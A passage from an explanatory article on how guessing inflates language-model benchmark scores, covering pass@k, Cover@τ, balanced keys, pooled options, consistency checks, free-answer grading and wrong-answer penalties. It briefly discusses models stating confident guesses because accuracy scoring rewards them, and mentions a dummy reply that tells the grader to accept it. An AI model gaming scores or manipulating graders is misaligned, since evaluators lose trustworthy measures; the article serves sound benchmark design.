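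For one of the small models, DeepScaleR, the 2-point loss comes from 33 problems that only the base model ever solved, compared with about 12 that only the trained model solved. At least one of the 33 doesn't look like a lucky guess. Its answer is 179/250, which few lists of common answers would include, and the base model reached it by correct counting. A trained model gave the wrong answer 89/125 in 125 of 128 replies.

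However, base models make more guesses. In Yang's training runs, reinforcement learning cut the average number of different answers per problem from 18.2 to about 4. That gives the base model over four times as many chances to be right on a problem that neither model understands. By 4,096 attempts, the trained models trailed the base models by only 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, so a few lucky answers could account for much of the difference.

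A model that Yang trained on written solutions gave 8.6 different answers per problem, less than half as many as the base model, yet it solved 24 more problems. Trying more answers can't explain that lead, so it is better evidence that training can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

Zhou (2026) argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that the losses are concentrated in problems that the base model rarely solves. These are problems it solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has a better than 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts, which requires a success rate above 0.2%. A guesser that chose evenly among 50 plausible numbers, one of them correct, would have a success rate of 2%, so every problem would fall into this group. We can't tell from correct final answers alone how many of the base model's rare successes are sound solutions.

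*Steepest Paths First* (2026) filters out lucky guesses by crediting an attempt only if its answer is correct and another model accepts its reasoning. In a check of these judgements on 50 hard problems, with 192 attempts at each, the base model solved 25 in its thinking mode, while two trained versions solved 23 and 30. With thinking mode off, the base model solved 5 and the trained versions solved 26 each. Neither comparison clearly shows that training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Differences of a few problems out of 50 mean little, but the gap between 5 and 26 is too large to be luck.

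### Leaving out multiple choice

The simplest response is to leave multiple-choice tests out of pass@k studies. Chen, Lu and colleagues did this in *INFUSER*, a June 2026 paper on models that generate their own training questions, because a model can raise its pass@k on such tests by sampling many guesses. They plotted four mathematics benchmarks and BBEH, a reasoning benchmark whose range of answers they considered broad enough. Their trained model stayed ahead of the base model up to 128 attempts on the mathematics benchmarks, but the base model caught up at four attempts on BBEH.

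Excluding multiple choice removes the worst cases, but guessing can still earn points on numeric tests. One of the four mathematics benchmarks was a 500-problem subset of MATH, where the list of common answers scores well. AIME is harder to guess because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but 128 different guesses per problem would still earn an expected 12.8% if the answers were evenly spread.

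Excluding multiple-choice problems can also leave a very short test. *ProxyThinker* (2025) removed them from its version of MathVision, a visual mathematics benchmark, and had 114 problems left, so each problem is worth almost a percentage point of the score.

Rules about which items are guessable should account for the number of attempts. A rubric in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates the risk as minimal when guessing succeeds less than about 10% of the time. That threshold is reasonable for a single attempt, but an item that a guesser gets right 9% of the time has a pass@10 of 61%.

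### Requiring repeated success

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) proposed Cover@τ, which still uses many attempts but requires more than one success. It is the share of items that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. At τ = 0.8, for example, an item counts only if at least 80% of the attempts are correct.

A uniform guesser has a 25% success rate on every four-option item. Over many attempts, its Cover@0.2 therefore approaches 100% and its Cover@0.8 approaches 0%. With only ten attempts per item, results vary by luck, so the guesser gets at least two right on 76% of items and at least eight right on 0.04%.

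| Dummy on four-option items with a balanced key | pass@10 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform guesser, in the long run | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Uniform guesser, ten attempts per item | 94% | 76% | 0.04% |
| Always the same letter | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A low threshold is useful only if it is above the guesser's success rate. Dragoi and colleagues report results at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8. The lower one would be worthless on a test with two to five options, but they used it mainly on mathematics problems without a short list of options, where it is harder to meet.

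A high threshold eliminates random guessers but not constant ones. A dummy that always answers B is right on every attempt at the items where B is correct, so its Cover@τ equals the share of items whose answer is B, for any τ above 0. The constant-answer baseline is therefore the right floor at high thresholds.

Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. All thresholds have equal weight when k = 1, but when k = 256, about 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%. An item that a model solves in 1% of attempts therefore counts almost as much in pass@256 as one it always solves.

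On one set of probability problems, the test answers took only 30 different values, and the base model eventually solved every problem within 8,192 attempts. A dummy that knew the 30 values could solve every problem within 30 attempts by trying each value once. On harder versions of five kinds of mathematics problem, the measures have the following averages. GRPO and KL-Cov are two reinforcement learning methods.

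| | One attempt | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| Trained with GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| Trained with KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The base model solves hardly anything reliably, and both trained models are well ahead of it at either threshold. These results don't refute the claim that training removes rare solutions, because Cover@0.2 measures what a model can solve dependably and gives no credit for a problem it solves properly in one attempt out of a hundred.

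### Formal proofs and code

A formal proof is written in a language that a program can check step by step. A guesser can't score by submitting common final answers, because the whole proof has to be valid. Random text has practically no chance of passing, even with thousands of attempts. A proof that a model finds on its thousandth attempt is as good as one found on the first, provided that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

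The floor may still be slightly above zero. Proof checkers such as Lean have short commands that try to finish a proof automatically, and a dummy that tried each of them on every theorem would prove some easy ones. But it would soon run out of commands to try, so further attempts would add little.

Code has similar protection if the tests are thorough. Yue and colleagues rely on this when they argue that it is nearly impossible to pass all the unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check its output, by guessing. Weak tests give less protection. Suppose a function should return True or False and the tests try only five inputs. A program with random outputs passes 1 time in 32, and the chance that at least one of 100 such programs passes is 96%. With 30 inputs, that chance falls to about one in ten million.

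Real errors are seldom random, and a plausible but wrong program may pass the tests far more often than a random one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* points out that drawing more samples doesn't make a checker less likely to accept a wrong solution. If a model's wrong programs pass the tests 1% of the time, a problem it can't solve has a 63% chance of counting as solved within 100 attempts.

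## How can a benchmark be built so that guessing earns little?

A designer can reduce what guessing earns by changing the answer key, the options, how many times each question is asked, the reply format or the scoring rule. Each change works against only some dummy models. The table shows the effect on four-option items, where a uniform guesser normally scores 25%.

| Design | Uniform guesser | A guesser it doesn't stop | Main cost |
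| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance the answer key | 25% | Any dummy still gets 25% | Fewer items, or more writing |
| Pool the options of five questions | 5% | One that can tell which options belong to which question: 25% | Needs related questions |
| Require the right answer in every rotation of the options | 0.4% | A fixed rule about the options' wording: about 25% | Four replies per item |
| Make "none of the others" correct every time | 25% | Always choosing it: 100% | A harder and different task |
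| Ask for a free answer | Close to 0% | Any wrong answer the grader accepts | Many items become unusable |
| Deduct a third of a point per wrong answer | 0% | Always choosing the most common letter, if the key is uneven | Also measures willingness to answer |

### Balancing the answer key

Cheng, Dai and Sun balanced the correct answers within each question type in a benchmark they released with *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), a small model that chooses among declared options. The benchmark has 7,305 questions of 15 types, most of them about positions and routes on a map. For each type, they grouped candidate questions by correct answer and drew the same number from each group, so no constant answer can beat chance on any type. Always giving the same answer scores 34.3% on the 2,250 questions they used to compare models.

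An older set of 68 questions in the same paper shows the benefit. Always giving that set's most common answer scores 64.7%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67.6%, which is two more right answers. On the balanced benchmark, the same model scored 63.1%, which is lower but much better evidence of ability because it is almost 29 points above the score from always giving the same answer.

When one answer is rarer than another, balancing them means dropping or adding items. The made-up test has 26 Yes items and 14 No items, so the designer must drop 12 Yes items or write 12 new No items. Option letters are easier to balance, because the designer can reorder the options until each letter is correct ten times. If the designer drops the 12 items and reorders the options, the best constant answers earn 27 points out of 88, or 31%, instead of 43%.

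A balanced test can misrepresent how a model will perform in use. Suppose a model judges whether commands are safe to run, and is right on 90% of the safe ones and 90% of the dangerous ones. It scores 90% on a balanced test. If only 10 in 1,000 real commands are dangerous, it will flag 9 dangerous commands and 99 safe ones, so 92% of the commands it flags will be safe.

Balancing the answers within a family also leaves other patterns in place. If Yes were correct on most large maps and No on most small ones, a rule based only on map size would still beat chance.

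### Pooling the options of several questions

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) take several questions about the same passage, image, video or topic and combine their answer options into one list. The model assigns an option to each question and may use each option only once. Five four-option questions give a list of 20, so a random assignment has a 1 in 20 chance of getting any given question right.

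The chance of getting all five right follows step by step. The first guess is right with probability 1/20. If it is, 19 options remain for the second question, then 18, 17 and 16:

1/20 × 1/19 × 1/18 × 1/17 × 1/16 = 1/1,860,480

A guesser that answers the five questions separately gets them all right with probability (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. For N questions with M pooled options, the probability is (M − N)!/M!.

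All eighteen models in the study lost accuracy on every benchmark they were tested on when the answer options were pooled. The table gives results, in percent, for QuALITY, a test of reading long articles. The third column shows what the pooled score would be if the model guessed at random on the questions it couldn't answer and pooling only lowered its odds of guessing correctly.

| Model | Separate questions | Pooled, if only luck changed | Pooled, actual | All five right, separate | All five right, pooled |
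| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5 | 94.3 | 92.3 | 78.7 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.7 | 84.4 | 78.7 | 51.3 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7 | 78.1 | 69.0 | 38.0 | 17.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6 | 70.4 | 56.2 | 28.3 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 | 62.5 | 46.7 | 20.0 | 3.7 |

Eltahir and colleagues call the lost accuracy "elimination credit", meaning points a model earned by ruling out a question's own wrong options. Worse odds for blind guesses explain only about 8 of the 24 points Qwen2.5-7B lost. The rest could be elimination credit, or it could come from a harder task, because the answers to neighbouring questions make tempting wrong options.

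To check whether the long list itself was the problem, the researchers replaced every wrong option with a correct answer from another group. Five models that had averaged 75.8% on separate questions then averaged 84.2%, and the researchers conclude that the format does not lower accuracy. But the replacement options were about other articles and were easy to reject, which could have hidden a drop.

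Another of their experiments suggests that there is one. They pooled questions from different passages of RACE, a school reading test, and kept each question's own options. The extra options should have been easy to reject, yet the five models averaged 77.5%, compared with 89.1% on separate questions and 71.6% when the pooled questions shared a passage. The prompt contained four passages, so the extra reading may explain part of the drop.

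The 1-in-20 floor also applies only to a guesser that can't tell which options belong to which question. On QuALITY, between 82% and 97% of the models' choices came from the question's own four options. A program that matched options to questions equally well and then guessed would be right 20% to 24% of the time, so pooling barely lowers the floor for such a guesser.

Pooling can also create errors in the answer key, if an option written for one question correctly answers another. Three models screened 1,500 QuALITY questions for this, and at least two of them flagged a second possible answer for 7.5% of the questions. Leaving out the affected groups raised the share of groups that Gemini 3.6 Flash got completely right from 52.0% to 56.2%.

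### Asking the same question several times

CircularEval, a scoring method that Eltahir and colleagues compare with their own, presents each four-option item four times with the options rotated and gives credit only if the model is right every time. A uniform guesser earns credit with probability (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. A dummy that always answers B scores 0, because the correct option is in position B in only one of the four versions.

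Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, present each five-option question in 26 versions. Ten versions have five options, and in some of these "none of the above" replaces a wrong option. Eight versions have two options and eight have three. The table shows how often a random guesser reaches a given number of right answers on ten five-option versions.

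| Right answers out of 10 | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 89% |
| At least 5 | 3.3% |
| At least 6 | 0.6% |
| At least 8 | 0.008% |
| All 10 | 0.00001% |

Averaging over the versions instead raises the score a guesser can expect. A guesser expects 2 right answers from the ten five-option versions, 4 from the eight with two options and 2.7 from the eight with three, which is 33% of the 26, compared with 20% on the original item. The low floor comes from requiring consistency, so a benchmark that only averages altered versions may be easier to guess than the original.

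On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, GPT-4o answered 85% of the original items correctly, and it answered 73% of items correctly in all 26 versions. MedLlama3 and BioMedical Llama3 scored almost the same on the original items, at 74% and 73%, but they answered only 18% and 31% of items correctly in all 26 versions.

The researchers' headline score removes most of this protection. It multiplies ordinary accuracy by 1 minus the gap between ordinary accuracy and fully consistent accuracy, which is the share of items a model gets right in every version. A random guesser with 20% ordinary accuracy and almost 0% consistent accuracy scores about 0.20 × 0.80, or 16%. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy and no fully consistent items would score 0.90 × 0.10, or 9%, which is less than the guesser. Fully consistent accuracy alone is easier to interpret.

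The guessing probabilities also apply only if each guess is independent. A rule such as "pick the longest option" gives the same answer in every rotation, so its score doesn't fall. On the Ukrainian judges' examination, picking the option with the most words would still score 30.1% if the test required a right answer in all four rotations.

Requiring full consistency means collecting 33,098 replies from each model, one for each of the 26 versions of the 1,273 MedQA items. It also penalizes occasional errors heavily. A model that is right 98% of the time, independently on each version, gets all 26 right on only 59% of the items.

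The altered versions should also require the same knowledge as the original. Cheng and colleagues asked their model which of five ranges contained the length of the shortest route through each of 300 mazes, and whether that length was odd or even. When the model chose the right range, its odd-or-even answer was right 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. They conclude that the model recognises which range a maze belongs to without computing the distance. But the model could have chosen the range from a rough estimate of the distance, which wouldn't be precise enough to tell odd from even. Failing the odd-or-even question therefore doesn't show that the model guessed the range.

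### "None of the others" as the correct option

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct option in every question with "None of the other answers". This became the correct option, so a model could no longer succeed by recognising a familiar answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% of its original value on MMLU and 50% on a private university entrance exam. The falls ranged from 10% to 93%.

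| Model, on MMLU in English | Original accuracy | With the correct option replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |

Blind guessing on the original test can't explain these falls. The number of options is unchanged, so a model that could answer some questions and guessed evenly on the rest would score the same on both tests. The altered test must require something new, or the models must be avoiding the new option. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so avoidance clearly plays a part. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned from ordinary exams that this option is seldom correct.

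The design is the weakest possible defence against guessing. The same option is correct on every item, so a dummy model that always chooses it scores 100%.

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) took a benchmark with k options per item and substituted "none" for the correct option on 1/k of the items and for a wrong option on the rest, so always choosing "none" scores exactly chance. Although the models could work out an answer before seeing the options, most scored 10 to 20 points lower than with the ordinary options.

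They also looked at which kind of mistake caused the fall. When "none" was wrong, DeepSeek-R1-70B chose it only 6% of the time, so the new option was not much of a distraction. When "none" was right, the model missed it 42% of the time and picked a wrong option instead. (The published rates imply that "none" was correct on roughly 37% of the items in this analysis, perhaps because some of the tests have fewer than four options. A dummy that always chose it would have scored 37% there.)

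When the right option is missing, some of a model's wrong choices are probably guesses. But the model could also have the right answer and still avoid "none", or the official answer may have been only the best of four, which makes another option defensible once it is removed. The best way to separate these cases would be to look at items the model had answered correctly before it was shown the options. If it then failed to choose "none", the reason can't be that it lacked the right answer.

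The size of the fall is therefore a poor estimate of how much guessing contributed to the original score. It measures how well a model rejects every wrong option, which is a useful skill in itself. Sánchez Salido and colleagues' *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a summary of the later journal version, reports much smaller falls for models trained specifically to reason.

### Free answers and the errors of the grader

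Without answer options, a model has no wrong answers to eliminate. Raman and colleagues tested models on the same questions with and without options, and models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning. Lucky guesses explain only part of this gap. A model that can answer 60% of the questions without options, and guesses among four options on the rest, should score 70%. Most of the reasoning models scored higher than this calculation predicts.

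Without answer options, grading again requires deciding whether a reply matches the key. Chandak and colleagues give the model under test the question without options, then use a second model to check whether the reply matches the reference answer. A program can check replies to MATH problems exactly, so the researchers could measure how well each evaluation method agreed with the program's grades. They used Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

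| How the reply to a MATH problem gets its mark | Agreement with the exact check (π) |
| --- | --- |
| A 1.7-billion-parameter model compares it with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judges it without the reference | 0.72 |
| The model under test chooses among four options instead | 0.26 |

In about 85% of the multiple-choice errors, the model got the item right with options and wrong without them. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, where the answers are in ordinary language, recent matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

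The grader's mistakes set the new floor. Let f be the share of wrong answers that the matcher accepts and r the share of right answers that it rejects. A model whose true accuracy is a gets an expected score of

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f

If the matcher accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 3% of right ones, a model that is right 60% of the time scores 59%, and one that is always wrong scores 2%. But these rates come from ordinary replies. A reply that lists five possible answers, or is vague enough to fit several, may pass far more often, and Chandak and colleagues didn't test the matcher against such tricks. A benchmark designer can run that test with a few dummy models: one that sends an empty reply, one that repeats the question, one that lists the most common answers and one that tells the grader to accept the reply.

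Converting the multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones eliminated more than half of those examined, because many were too vague without their options or had several correct answers. The remaining questions were more heavily about science and mathematics, so the new test covered a different mix of subjects. Running it on 17 models cost no more than running the multiple-choice version, because the models wrote longer replies when given options.

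Raman and colleagues propose a compromise in which the model works out an answer before seeing the options, then picks the option that fits it. Grading stays automatic, and the model can't work backwards from the options. But a program that ignores the question still averages 25% on four-option items.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose answer has a probability c of being right can expect c − L(1 − c) points from giving it. That is more than 0 only when

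c > L / (1 + L)

The table lists this break-even confidence and a uniform guesser's expected points per item for several penalties. A dummy that always abstains scores 0 in every row.

| Penalty L | Break-even confidence | Guesser, Yes/No | Guesser, four options | Guesser, ten options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0.33 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | −0.50 | −0.80 |
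| 3 | 75% | −1.00 | −2.00 | −2.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −4.00 | −6.50 | −8.00 |

The penalty of 1/3 is the old examination rule for questions with four options. A single penalty can't cancel guessing in a test of mixed formats. With this one, a Yes/No guesser still earns a third of a point per item on average. Guessing can also earn points when the answer key is uneven. Even with a penalty of 1, always answering Yes on the made-up test's 40 Yes/No items earns 26 − 14 = 12 points.

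Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. Plain accuracy sets L to 0, so even an answer with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. They argue that choosing and tuning models by such scores leads developers to favour models that guess.

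Suppose two models can each solve 60 of 100 four-option items. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right on average. Plain accuracy gives them 60 and 70. If each wrong answer loses 1/3 of a point, both score 60. If each loses a full point, the first scores 60 and the second 40.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question's instructions in the main benchmarks, instead of adding separate hallucination tests. (Their 2025 text gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.) They tried this on 4,326 short factual questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below 0 at penalties equivalent to 3 and 9, so a dummy that always abstained would have beaten them.

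The researchers then had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered plain accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the penalty was stated, the same technique raised every model's score. It also scored higher at a penalty of 0, but for that case they had changed the method to pick the better of the two answers.

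The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this is not new, and Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work on penalties. They add the proposal to state the penalty openly and use it in the benchmarks that developers already care about.

A more serious difficulty is that new scoring rules may remove only part of the incentive to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about scoring but adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, so training on their preferences also rewards confidence.

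The arithmetic also shows only which behaviour earns the most points, not how much of today's overconfidence comes from optimising for accuracy. Announcing a penalty does change behaviour, since the four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But their negative scores at the higher penalties show that they still answered too often. Getting models to abstain often enough probably depends on developers training for the new scores.

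The choice of penalty is also somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that how serious an error is depends on the use, and they suggest testing several thresholds. A penalized score mixes knowledge with judgement about when to answer, so it should be reported with plain accuracy and the share of items the model declined.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) suggests that hedging in ordinary replies is a poor substitute for an explicit "I don't know". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Treating every hedge as an abstention would therefore discard many right answers and leave most of the wrong ones.

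A benchmark that lets models abstain should also be checked with a dummy that always abstains. Eltahir and colleagues removed the correct options from two of every five pooled questions and allowed the reply "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash still answered 16.7% of the unanswerable questions, and Qwen3-8B answered 99.8%. A dummy that always replies "none" would score a perfect 0% here, but it would also decline every answerable question. Judging a model therefore requires both the share of unanswerable questions it answers and the share of answerable questions it declines, which was 20.3% for Gemini.

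The format matters here too. When the researchers asked the questions separately and listed "none of these" as an option, Qwen3-8B answered only 45.7% of the unanswerable ones.

### What a report should state

A reader can interpret a score only if the report states which dummy model set the floor and where that model's constants came from. The table gives an example for the made-up test, with an invented count of unreadable replies.

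| Detail | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Dummy | A uniform guesser, and the best constant answer for each format |
| Source of the constants | The test's own key, which makes the constant-answer baseline slightly too high |
| Floor for Yes/No | 20 of 40 for the guesser, 26 for the constant |
| Floor for four options | 10 of 40 for the guesser, 14 for the constant |
| Floor for numbers | About 0 of 20 for the guesser, 3 for the constant |
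| Number of items | 100, with one attempt at each; the guesser's total has a standard deviation of 4.2 |
| Unreadable replies | 6, counted as wrong; accuracy on the other 94 given separately |

How a benchmark counts missing or cut-off replies can decide a ranking. While preparing their paper, Cheng and colleagues found that one model had been given a score of 20.8% on a task it actually got right 90.9% of the time, because the scorer had counted cut-off replies as wrong. In their comparison on 2,250 questions, their own model answered everything and scored 84.4%. GPT-5 scored 80.0%, but it gave no usable answer to 365 questions, which were counted as errors. It was right on about 95% of the questions it did answer.

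Neither of GPT-5's figures is enough alone. Counting missing replies as failures makes sense when a program needs a decision, because it can't use a missing reply. Leaving them out gives a better measure of the answers GPT-5 gave, but may overstate its performance if the questions it failed to answer were the hardest.

Some designs require more detail in the report. For a test with free answers, the report should name the matcher and give its two error rates. For a test with penalties, it should state whether the prompt mentioned them. If the test uses altered versions of each item, the report should give the number of versions and state whether a model had to get all of them right.
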